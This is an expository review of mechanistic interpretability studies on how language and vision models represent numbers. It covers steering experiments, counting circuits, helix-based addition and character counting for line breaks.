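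The researchers summarised the effect with the Spearman correlation between the strength of the push and the model's answer, using 100 new people or places per property. The correlation was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Spearman correlation measures only the order of the answers, so pushes that each add one year score as well as pushes that each add a century. These results are good evidence that the directions affect the answer, but they don't show that a researcher can set the answer to a chosen year.

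Heinzerling and Inui take the lower scores to mean that the model represents population and longitude less well. Their regressions do not fit this explanation, because elevation was the hardest property to predict from the activations (R² of 0.43, compared with at least 0.79 for the others) but one of the easiest to steer. As with colour, decoding accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a property can be steered.

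The pushes also changed answers about other properties. A push along a birth-year direction changed the year of death, with a correlation of 0.68, which is reasonable because people born later usually die later. But in the 7-billion-parameter model, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for unrelated ones, so much of the effect could come from a general direction for larger numbers. The gap was wider in the 13-billion-parameter model, at 0.85 and 0.58. Elevation and population could help distinguish a general effect from a specific one, because higher places tend to have fewer inhabitants. A general push would raise both numbers, while a push that matched the real relationship would raise one and lower the other.

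Each edit covered five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens, partly because later layers can undo a change made in a single layer, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of where the model uses the information. Heinzerling and Inui also say that changing activations along one direction is probably too simple, since the properties occupy several directions.

### Comparing quantities in early and late layers

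A model can state a number without comparing it with anything. Cacioli tested whether magnitude directions affect comparisons, using his questions that compare quantities written in different forms. He pushed activations along a direction that a probe had learned for the logarithm of a number, measured the change in the probability of the model's answer, and compared it with the effect of ten random directions. For each model, he tested an early layer and the later layer where the logarithmic geometry was clearest:

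| Model and layer | Average change in probability | Effect relative to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 5 | 2.8 points | 4.07 times |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 23 | 0.1 or 1.1 points | 1.22 times |
| Mistral 7B, layer 13 | 1.1 points | 2.85 times |
| Mistral 7B, layer 22 | 0.1 points | 2.29 times |

Cacioli concludes that early layers use magnitude for comparison, while later layers, despite their clearer geometry, do not use it in a way this intervention can detect. Stronger pushes had larger effects in the early layers, which supports the first part of this conclusion. But even the largest of the four effects, a change of 2.8 percentage points, is small and would rarely alter which answer the model prefers.

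The size of the late effect in Llama is also uncertain, because it is 0.001 in the paper's table and 0.011 in the text. The text's value fits the reported ratio, since dividing it by the 0.009 given there for random directions yields 1.22. The early effect is about 2.5 times the late one if the text is correct, and 28 times if the table is. In Mistral, the two layers differ much less relative to random directions, so the contrast in the ratios comes mainly from Llama.

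The data also do not determine the direction. Cacioli trained each probe on 26 numbers, but the activations have 4,096 coordinates, so infinitely many directions fit the numbers perfectly. As a check, he confirmed that the main direction of variation in the activations correlated with the logarithms of the numbers at more than 0.80. This shows that the layer contains a magnitude direction, but not that the probe found it. An accurate probe's direction can also be poor for steering, as with colour.

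The comparison of layers was exploratory. Cacioli's planned test failed in both models. It used pairs of numerals, which the models already compared correctly at least 97.6% of the time, and he attributes the failure to this high accuracy, which left the pushes little room to change the answers. That is plausible, but the result for early layers still needs to be repeated with new questions and a better estimate of the direction.

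### A vision transformer trained to count

Counting objects gives researchers more control, because they can add or remove an object without changing the rest of the image. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten objects and compared the results of patching and probing it. The transformer had 12 layers and an extra token, the CLS token, which doesn't represent any particular part of the image and supplies the final answer.

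The images contained black squares that filled one patch and rectangles that filled three, so each token covered either background or part of one object. Mixing the shapes also partly separated count from area, since one rectangle has the same area as three squares. The trained model counted perfectly, including on images it had not seen.

In the main example, one image contained a square, A, and a rectangle, B, while the other contained only A. Huang and Chang copied three groups of tokens between the images, each in both directions, which made six experiments. They also trained linear probes to predict the total count from single tokens:

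| Tokens copied | Layers where the answer changed | Probe accuracy for these tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Object B, or the empty patches in its place | Early | Low in the early layers |
| Object A, which is in both images | Middle | Rising in the middle layers, over 90% only in the final ones |
| CLS token | Final | Over 90% already in the middle layers |

The first result is expected, because copying B in an early layer adds an object. The second is more surprising, because copying A's activation from the two-object image made the model answer 2 for an image with one object, even though A looks the same in both. By the middle layers, attention must have added information about the rest of the image to A's token.

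That information doesn't seem to be the total count. Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's activation from a three-object image into an image that contained only the rectangle. The answer rose from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The same edit with a four-object image also gave 2. The token may instead encode something like whether other objects are present, which would explain why a probe for the exact total does poorly on it. Training a probe to distinguish one object from several would test this. The probes' accuracy could also have been lowered by having only 750 training images for activations with 768 coordinates, although the same number of images was enough for the CLS token.

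In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the object tokens, but changing those tokens had no effect on the answer. This is partly inevitable because the answer comes from the CLS token, and once attention has copied information there for the last time, no other token can influence the answer. The count in the object tokens may be left over from earlier steps.

In the middle layers, the CLS token contained the count, but replacing it did not change the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding new information to the token at that stage. If so, the object tokens, which the experiment left unchanged, could have supplied the original count again. The CLS token alone does not yet determine the answer, but the model may still use what it contains. Comparing the effect of copying both the CLS and object tokens to the effect of copying only the object tokens would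 show whether the CLS token contributes.

Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images. All the tests used one trained model and two simple shapes, so the exact layers are unlikely to be the same in other networks.

### From image tokens to the answer in Qwen2.5-VL

The count also moves between tokens in a general-purpose vision-language model. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which gave the correct number of dots for 76% of images with one to ten dots. They patched 100 pairs of images like the one described above and recorded how often the answer changed to the count in the other image.

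Before layer 15, copying the image tokens usually changed the answer. From layer 15, their effect fell sharply, while the effect of the last prompt token rose to a peak at layer 23. Copying the question tokens had almost no effect, so the count seems to travel directly from the image tokens to the last token, where the model produces its answer. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL showed the same pattern. In LLaVA-1.5, the influence of the image tokens also declined, but the last prompt token did not take over. Che and colleagues suggest that this part of the model is underdeveloped, which fits LLaVA-1.5's accuracy of only 24% on the dots.

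To see when the answer forms, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers. The correct number began to appear among the ten most likely tokens between layers 19 and 26, and became the most likely one at layers 27 and 28. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence for the order of events. However, the patching doesn't show whether the image tokens contain a count or the total black area, because all the dots had the same radius.

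Attention in each layer of Qwen2.5-VL consists of 28 parallel units, called heads, each of which copies different information between tokens. Che and colleagues patched the 784 heads one at a time and classed 43 of them (5.5%) as important for counting. They also developed HeadLens, a method that translates a head's output into the words it makes more likely. The table shows three of the most important heads in late layers and three in middle layers:

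| Head | Importance score | Attention on the image | Correct count among its ten top words | Correct count as its top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 26, head 26 | 0.80 | 3% | 83% | 55% |
| Layer 26, head 24 | 0.79 | 30% | 83% | 53% |
| Layer 26, head 25 | 0.72 | 31% | 92% | 77% |
| Layer 18, head 10 | 0.52 | 94% | 13% | 3% |
| Layer 16, head 1 | 0.39 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Layer 19, head 23 | 0.15 | 54% | 30% | 14% |

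Che and colleagues call the late heads "counting aggregation heads" because these heads collect count information that earlier layers have already moved out of the image tokens. They describe the middle heads as "cross-modal routing heads" that turn image information into number concepts. The evidence for the late heads is fairly strong, since patching them affects the answer and their output usually favours the correct number. The evidence supports the claim that the middle heads carry something from the image, but it is less clear that they carry a number. The outputs of heads 18.10 and 16.1 rarely favour the correct count, and Che and colleagues write in their appendix that routing heads do not directly encode numerical information.

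Two other labels depend even more on HeadLens. Che and colleagues identify "visual grounding heads" in layer 1, which they say extract colour and shape, and a head in layer 26 that detects whether any object is present. None of these heads is among the 20 most important for counting. They may do what their labels suggest, but the patching results give little reason to think that counting depends on any one of them.

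Che and colleagues then tried to improve the model's counting. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 simple images, trained its attention to focus on the objects, and sharpened the attention of the heads they had identified. Accuracy on 180 realistic images rose from 73.5% to 79.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, to 82.3% when they also trained the attention, and to 84.8% when they also sharpened the chosen heads. The sharpening added 2.5 points, or four to five images. This supports their account of the heads only if sharpening other heads helps less.

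Many of the heads that matter for counting also matter for other tasks. The researchers replaced each head's output with its average and ranked the heads by how much this harmed performance. About half of the top 20 heads for counting were also in the top 20 for tasks that require reasoning about images. The top heads for recognising colours overlapped little with those for the other tasks. Some of the "counting" heads may therefore pass on whatever information about the image a question requires.

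### How training changes the layer of transition

Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Getting to the Point*, tested whether the way a model learns to count affects when it stops needing the image tokens. They fine-tuned two versions of each of four vision-language models on images of one to nine objects. One version learned to give the number directly, and the other learned to write the coordinates of every object before the total.

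One study patched 5,184 pairs of images that showed the same kind of object in different numbers. At each layer, the researchers replaced all of one image's tokens with those from the other image and recorded how often the model still gave the original count. It almost never did when they replaced the tokens in the early layers, and almost always did when they replaced them in the final layers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the change occurred at around layers 18 to 22, which broadly agrees with what Che and colleagues found in the same model before the study's additional training.

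After training on direct answers, the change was gradual, and the layer where it happened depended on the number of objects. Alghisi and colleagues suggest that larger counts may need more layers, and that a model could run out of them. After training with coordinates, the change happened at about the same layer for every count. The larger models from two other families, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3.5, showed a similar difference, though at different layers. The smaller Qwen model did not.

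Other experiments by Alghisi and colleagues suggest that the models work out the total from the coordinates they have written. When the models were given the correct coordinates with a black image, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points, but removing one coordinate reduced it by more than 80. Changing the image tokens therefore affects the total mainly by changing those coordinates. Finding the next object could take the same number of layers whether the image contains two objects or nine, in which case the fixed layer of transition would reflect how the model locates a single object and not how it represents the total. This explanation is simpler than Alghisi and colleagues' proposal that pointing may encourage the model to form a more stable representation of the count.

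This would also help to explain how the models handle larger numbers. On images with 10 to 18 objects, more than in any training image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 32.0% of the time after direct training and 46.2% after training with coordinates. Counting the coordinates it wrote gave the right number 95.0% of the time. The model could find nearly all the objects but often failed to turn the list into a correct total.

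### Dormant pathways

Editing activations along a direction can change a model's answer even if the model never normally uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such an edit can activate a dormant pathway, a part of the network that could affect the output but doesn't do so on ordinary inputs.

Suppose an activation for n objects is (n, 0). Later layers ignore the first coordinate and get the count from somewhere else, but they add twice the second coordinate to their answer. Since the second coordinate is always 0, this normally has no effect. A researcher patches along the direction (0.71, 0.71), copying the component from a run on five objects into a run on three. This changes the activation from (3, 0) to (4, 1), and the answer rises from 3 to 5. The edit appears to work, although the model never uses this activation to get the count.

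Copying the whole activation would reveal the mistake, because it would produce (5, 0) and the answer would stay at 3. The patching experiments on object counts all copied whole activations or whole head outputs, so this example does not apply to them directly. These experiments can still create combinations that no image would produce, such as a token from a two-object image surrounded by tokens from a one-object image. The changed answers in the middle layers of Huang and Chang's model come from such combinations.

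The edits by Heinzerling and Inui and by Cacioli are more exposed to this risk, as are the substitutions of colour directions. The risk is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction changes the output most, because the search can select one that works through a dormant pathway. Both number studies instead found directions by relating activations to numbers. In the example above, regression would give no weight to a coordinate that never varies. In a real network, a dormant coordinate could vary slightly and match the numbers by chance. This is a greater concern with Cacioli's 26 numbers than with the 1,000 people or places that Heinzerling and Inui used for each property.

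### Curved representations and null results

Moving activations in a straight line can also fail because the model stores the number on a curve, or spreads it over several heads or tokens so that changing one has little effect. Cacioli acknowledges this limitation in his late-layer result.

One response is to move activations along the curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this on several ordered concepts, including people's ages, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" and took activations from layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

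To steer from one age to another, the researchers replaced the activation with points along this curve or along the straight line between the same two averages. The model's preferred answer moved through the ages in between when they followed the curve, but jumped between distant ages when they followed the line. They also added up, along each path, how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model produces without intervention. For ages, the total was 5.21 with the curve and 13.49 with the line. Goodfire, the interpretability company involved in the work, reports in its summary, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, that straight-line steering between weekdays sometimes made the model predict words that were not days.

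The curve has an advantage over the straight line partly because of the method. A curve from 36 to 91 passes through or near the average activations for 37, 38 and so on, and inserting the average for an age should make the model name that age. The straight line skips these averages. The experiment shows that the activations can determine the answer, but not that the model moves along the curve when it adds two ages.

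Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a better test, in the opposite direction. They searched for activations that would make the model's output pass through the ages in order, without requiring the activations to lie on the curve. The resulting path matched the curve better than a straight line did (R² of 0.47 against 0.24). Some of the agreement could come from limiting the search to the main directions of the same activations. The match was also weaker for ages than for the other three concepts they tested this way (weekdays, months and letters), where R² was between 0.75 and 0.78.

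This work shows that a late layer can hold a number that affects the output, but it doesn't explain why Cacioli's pushes at layer 23 had so little effect. The straight line and the curve end at the same activation, so an edit along the straight line can also change the final age. The age study edited a number the model had calculated and was about to state, whereas Cacioli edited a quantity from the question that the model had to compare with another. The model may already have made that comparison by layer 23. Replacing the whole activation of one quantity at each layer, while the model makes the comparison, would help to settle this. If the answer stopped changing well before layer 23, the timing of the edit would explain the null result better than the shape of the representation.

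## Tracing how networks compute with quantities

Researchers who trace a computation try to identify the parts of the network that carry it out and work out what each one does. Interventions can show that an activation affects the answer, but not how. If a model answers "13" to "6 + 7 =", replacing the activation at the "6" with a different one may change the answer, but it won't show which parts of the network use that activation or how they combine it with the 7.

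A transformer's parts are mostly attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each layer has one MLP, which processes every token's vector separately. Each of its thousands of units takes the vector as input, and each active unit adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Researchers call a set of heads and MLPs a circuit if it can do a task almost as well as the whole model.

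### An early circuit in GPT-2

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) traces how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, makes a simple comparison. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model mostly continues with two digits above 32. The researchers ran parts of the model on an altered sentence whose start year ended in 01. Any part that helps to rule out years before 1732 should stop doing so on this input.

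"How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?" studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. A few attention heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs of the last four layers raise the probability of later years. When only this circuit received the real start year, valid years were 72.7 percentage points more probable than invalid ones, compared with 81.7 points in the unaltered model. When everything except the circuit received it, valid years were 36.6 points less probable than invalid ones. No single unit can make the comparison, because each unit always favours the same years and varies only in how strongly it does so, but the combined output of the ten most important units in one MLP roughly made it.

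Inside the circuit, the activations were arranged in order of the start year. Removing the directions that held this order barely changed the model's performance, so the MLPs may not use it. The circuit also became active when it should not have. When a sentence gave the year a war ended and asked when it started, GPT-2 still favoured later years.

### Numbers as a line and four circles

Addition is a harder test because it requires an exact answer. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three language models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

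They began with the activations for single numbers in GPT-J. The main direction of variation was close to a straight line for the numbers from 0 to 99, and there were also strong repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They therefore combined a line with a periodic code:

h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

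B(a) is a list of nine values that depend only on the number a, and C is a table of weights that turns them into an activation. A line and one circle together trace a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the version with four circles a helix.

To fit the helix, they projected the activations at each layer onto the 100 directions of greatest variation. They then used linear regression to find the weights that best predicted the resulting coordinates from B(a), and converted the result back to the full activation space.

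They then used activation patching to test whether the model could use the fitted helix in place of the real activation. For example, they might run the model on "24 + 5 =", replace the activation at 24 with the helix's prediction for 61, and measure how much the raw score for "66" rose. The table shows the average rise at the best layer of GPT-J for addition and five other tasks. For comparison, it also shows results for the circles without the line, the nine main directions of variation, and a polynomial (a smooth curve built from powers of a).

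| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

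For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activation and did better than the nine main directions. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. The helix also worked for numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark had left out of the fit. Deleting its directions harmed addition about as much as deleting the whole activation. In Pythia and Llama, the helix and the circles also outperformed the alternatives in most of the versions the researchers tried.

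The circles did almost as well without the line, so the line seems to add little to them. However, removing the line does not remove a number's approximate size, because the circle with period 100 contains much of the same information. Over the numbers from 0 to 99, the sine of that circle has a correlation of −0.78 with the number itself.

The helix describes activations less completely in other tasks. For multiplication by 1.5, it had only 66% of the effect of the real activation. For division by 5, the polynomial did just as well, which suggests that approximate size matters more there than the exact position on each circle. Values along the main direction jump at 100, so GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently.

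### The Clock algorithm

A network can add numbers on a circle by adding their angles. On a circle with period 10, 27 is at 252 degrees and 35 is at 180 degrees. The angles add up to 432 degrees, one full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position of the answer, 62, and of every other number ending in 2.

Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed this method in 2023 to explain how one-layer transformers learned modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that large language models use a version of it, which they call the Clock algorithm, for ordinary addition. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the steps are:

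1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the score of the correct answer.

The model needs several circles because one circle cannot identify the answer reliably. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, if the correct answer is 13, then 12 and 14 also get high scores on a slowly turning circle. Suppose a network scores each candidate answer c by how closely its angle matches the sum's on every circle, and adds up the results:

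score(c) = Σ cos(2π(a + b − c)/T)

With the four periods T in the helix, and equal weight for each circle, the scores are:

| Distance from the correct answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

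The period-100 circle hardly distinguishes the correct answer from its neighbours, but the shorter periods do so easily. The answers hardest to distinguish from the correct one are therefore 10 away, and GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were too low by 10 and 27.9% were too high by 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the low answers came from failing to carry, but these answers were not more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. The model therefore seems to go wrong when reading the answer from the helix rather than when building the helix.

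In this example, a candidate 100 away from the correct answer gets exactly the same score, so the network needs a longer period or the line to rule it out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested the parts of the algorithm in GPT-J. Patching 20 of its 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the 20 mainly carried the helices for a and b, five wrote the helix for a + b to the output, and four did some of both. Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs had 95% of the effect of patching all of them. When the researchers fixed all but about 1% of the MLP units at their average activations, the model got 80% of the prompts right. When they also replaced the inputs to the units they hadn't fixed with values calculated from the helix, the model kept about three-quarters of that performance.

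They also examined why a model would use circles when it has a line. The line is evidently too imprecise for exact sums. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations with an R² of 0.997 and added numbers by their positions on it. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

The least certain part of the account is step 3. The MLPs could build the new helix with the formula for adding angles:

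cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models do something like this, but they couldn't isolate the calculation. They treat the a + b helix in all three models as compelling evidence for the Clock algorithm. However, a network that had memorised every sum would also have to represent the answer, and could use the same helix. The patching results show that later layers can use an answer in this form, but not that earlier layers calculated it by rotation.

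The evidence is weaker still in Llama, where inserting the helix for a + b had less effect than in GPT-J and Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because its MLPs are designed differently. Even one-layer transformers can learn modular addition in more than one way, including by an alternative method called the Pizza algorithm.

### Addition by many narrow rules

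In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already described arithmetic in some of the same models very differently. In their account, a language model combines many simple rules, each of which narrows down the answer a little. One unit in Llama 3 8B, for example, is most active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range.

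For "226 − 68 =", suppose a second unit boosts numbers from 140 to 165 and a third boosts numbers ending in 8. Only 158 is boosted by all three. None of these units can subtract, but together they produce the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

Researchers used activation patching to find the circuit in Llama for each of the four basic arithmetic operations. On average, the circuits accounted for 96% of the model's performance. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the last token and only from layer 16 onwards, so they concentrated on the MLPs there. About 200 units per MLP layer, or 1.5% of the total in each, were enough for good performance.

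Nikankin and colleagues sorted these units by rules describing when each was active, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is in a certain range". They classified 91% of the units. This figure alone is not strong evidence, because they chose the types of rule after inspecting the units, and a unit needed to match only 60% of a rule's predictions.

Deleting units was a better test. When the researchers deleted all the units for one rule, accuracy on prompts that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, while accuracy on other prompts fell less. Deleting the units for the rules that applied to a particular prompt also reduced accuracy on that prompt much more than deleting the same number of units for rules that did not apply.

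Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching units than those it got right, but those units gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. The mistakes therefore did not come from a shortage of relevant rules.

These results are easier to reconcile with the helix than the two papers' titles suggest. The rules describe the behaviour of individual units, many of which read and write the information that the helix describes. A unit that follows a narrow rule, such as being active when the result ends in 8, could do so by reading the angle on a circle with period 10. A unit that detects even numbers could read a circle with period 2. A unit can also detect a range this way. If it is active only within 54 degrees of one point on the period-100 circle, it responds to about 30 consecutive numbers. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such periodic features, but regard them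 as only part of the mechanism.

The accounts differ on how general the mechanism is. A model that rotates angles accurately should be able to add any pair of numbers in the range, while a collection of rules can have gaps or rules that fail to apply when they should. Llama 3 8B has some of these failures, including units that are active for most, but not all, of the prompts that fit their rule. About 45% of the important units for each operation were specific to that operation, so the model doesn't use one set of units for all arithmetic. But neither study found a complete calculation that would show how much of the sum comes from rotation and how much from separate rules.

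### Adding months as numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8, then converting 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle, where moving halfway around would give the answer. It does much the same for days of the week and for hours.

The circles for this addition have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 12. As Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains, the model adds the numbers on each circle in parallel, keeping only the remainder after each full turn. The table also includes period 20, another that the model uses:

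| Period | 6 | August (8) | Sum | Numbers at this position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (0°) | 0 (0°) | 0 (0°) | 2, 4, 6, 8, ... |
| 5 | 1 (72°) | 3 (216°) | 4 (288°) | 4, 9, 14, 19, ... |
| 10 | 6 (216°) | 8 (288°) | 4 (144°) | 4, 14, 24, 34, ... |
| 20 | 6 (108°) | 8 (144°) | 14 (252°) | 14, 34, 54, 74, ... |

On a circle with period 12, August is at 240 degrees, and adding six months, or 180 degrees, gives February at 60 degrees. The number 14 would never appear in this calculation, and the model could not distinguish it from 2. Researchers can therefore find out which method the model uses by checking whether it distinguishes 14 from 2 partway through the calculation.

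Feucht and colleagues first looked for where the calculation takes place, using distributed alignment search. This method trains a small set of directions so that copying activations along them from one prompt to another changes the answer as predicted. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could replace the starting month almost perfectly. After this MLP, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could now replace the resulting month. The same change occurred in layer 18 for days, hours and ordinary addition. The circle of months did not reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, apparently too late for the model to have used it for the addition.

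They then copied activations between tasks. When they put the activation from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Across months, days and hours, the model converted the sum to the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, this was about as often as it answered such questions correctly without intervention.

Copying in the opposite direction gave clearer evidence against a circle with period 12. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but when Feucht and colleagues copied the activations into an addition prompt, the model produced a different number for each. In over 60% of cases, it gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and it never gave a month. Circles with periods up to 100 would explain the extra 100, since 14 and 114 are at the same point on all of them. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent hundreds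 because sums of months are always small.

This method also helped locate the source of some mistakes. For "twenty months after October", the model gave the wrong month, but copying the activation into an addition prompt could produce 30, the correct sum. This worked in 63% of interventions on month questions that the model got wrong. In these cases, the model seems to have failed when converting the sum to a month.

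Only 28 of the units in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2%, seem to account for most of its contribution to addition. Deleting them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while deleting all the other units in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 units fall into groups, each with its own period. Each unit is active at regular intervals and writes to the circle with its group's period. The vectors that a group's units write add up to an arrow pointing at the sum. Deleting only the two units with period 2 shifted probability towards neighbouring answers, as the example of the four circles would suggest.

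These units also suggest how the network might carry out the missing step in the Clock algorithm. Each unit in Llama's MLPs calculates two values from the activation and multiplies them. For the questions about months, days and hours, one value depends mainly on the starting point and the other mainly on the amount to add in about 17 of the 28 units. The formula for adding angles needs products of this kind. But in ordinary addition, both values depend on both numbers, so the units match the formula only loosely.

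Distributed alignment search selects directions for their effect on the answer, so it risks finding dormant pathways. Feucht and colleagues therefore also tested directions from probes that they had trained only to predict positions on the circles in ordinary addition. For "What month is four months after March?", for example, they changed the angles on the circles from those for 7 to those for 6, which should change the answer from July to June. Steering worked for months, days and hours, although they hadn't trained any of the probes on those tasks.

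However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size. They think this suggests that the circles alone may not fully override the rest of the calculation, and Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". An activation that large could also affect the model in ways a normal one does not. The steering shows that the model can turn these angles into months, but when the circles are their natural size, it probably combines the angles with other information.

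### Deciding where to break a line

Models also calculate with quantities that do not appear in their input. Many text files have a maximum line width, and a model that predicts such text has to calculate whether the next word will fit. It receives tokens of varying length, without being given the number of characters in each. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced this calculation in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

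In one example, the text has a maximum width of 50 characters, which the model has to infer from earlier lines. The current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more characters, including the space before it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

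The model first has to count characters. Attention heads in the first layer estimate the count at about four characters for each token since the last line break, and adjust it for longer or shorter tokens. Different heads cover different parts of the line. Five heads in this layer predict the position with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

A linear probe can also read the position accurately after these layers (R² of 0.985), but the positions lie along a curve rather than a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues found this curve, which twists through six dimensions, by averaging the activations for each position from 1 to 150. Positions close together in the text are close together on the curve. The curve lets the model keep neighbouring positions distinct without using very large activations for the later ones.

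The activations at line breaks contain a similar curve for line width. To compare the two, some attention heads rotate the position curve so that each point lines up with a slightly larger width. Suppose for simplicity that both curves were flat circles with 2 degrees per character. Position 42 would be at 84 degrees and width 50 at 100 degrees. A head that rotated positions by 16 degrees would match these two, and would also match position 92 with width 100. The same head can therefore detect that about eight characters remain, whatever the width.

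This would not work if position and width each lay along a single direction. Attention depends on multiplying the two vectors, and the product of two positive numbers keeps growing as either increases, so attention would not peak near the end of the line. One rotating head is not enough, because it can respond similarly to different distances, such as 5 and 17 characters. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter.

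Later layers represent the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the likely next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a linear boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real data, this boundary scored 0.91 at distinguishing places with and without a line break, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

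### Changing the model's count of characters

Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve for position by deleting its subspace, which made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens. They also replaced the average activation for position 42 with the average for other positions, but only within the curve's six-dimensional subspace. This changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". Replacing the model's representation of the number of characters remaining had a similar effect.

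They also used their account to find inputs that would mislead the model. Some of the heads that count characters from the last line break also attend to the string "@@", which appears in files that record changes to code, where it can mark a new starting point for the count. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium example, without changing the length of the line, drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction.

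The researchers then inserted 180 different pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect on the probability of a line break, which was 0.79 without an insertion. The few that reduced it sharply were mostly related to code or used as separators, and pairs that diverted the counting heads' attention more tended to have larger effects. The researchers changed only the text and let the model produce its own activations, which avoids a common problem with interventions.

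### Ten features or one curve

Before finding the curve, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes and patched activations, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They then turned to a dictionary of 10 million features, learned by a method related to the sparse autoencoder. Ten of these features responded to position in the line, each over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters. The ranges overlapped and became wider further along the line, much as one would expect from Weber's law.

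The features and the curve are two descriptions of the same representation. At most positions, two neighbouring features are active, and their relative strengths show where the position lies between them. Reconstructing the activations from the ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks. Features are easier to find because nobody has to know in advance what to look for, but the curve is easier to understand because a single rotation replaces a long list of interactions between features. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of working with features a "complexity tax".

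Sparse autoencoders can split a continuous property into more and more pieces as the dictionary grows, but dictionaries of different sizes divided this curve in similar ways. Some splitting did occur, as when three features covered about the same range of positions but two of them also depended on the line's width or the distance to its end.

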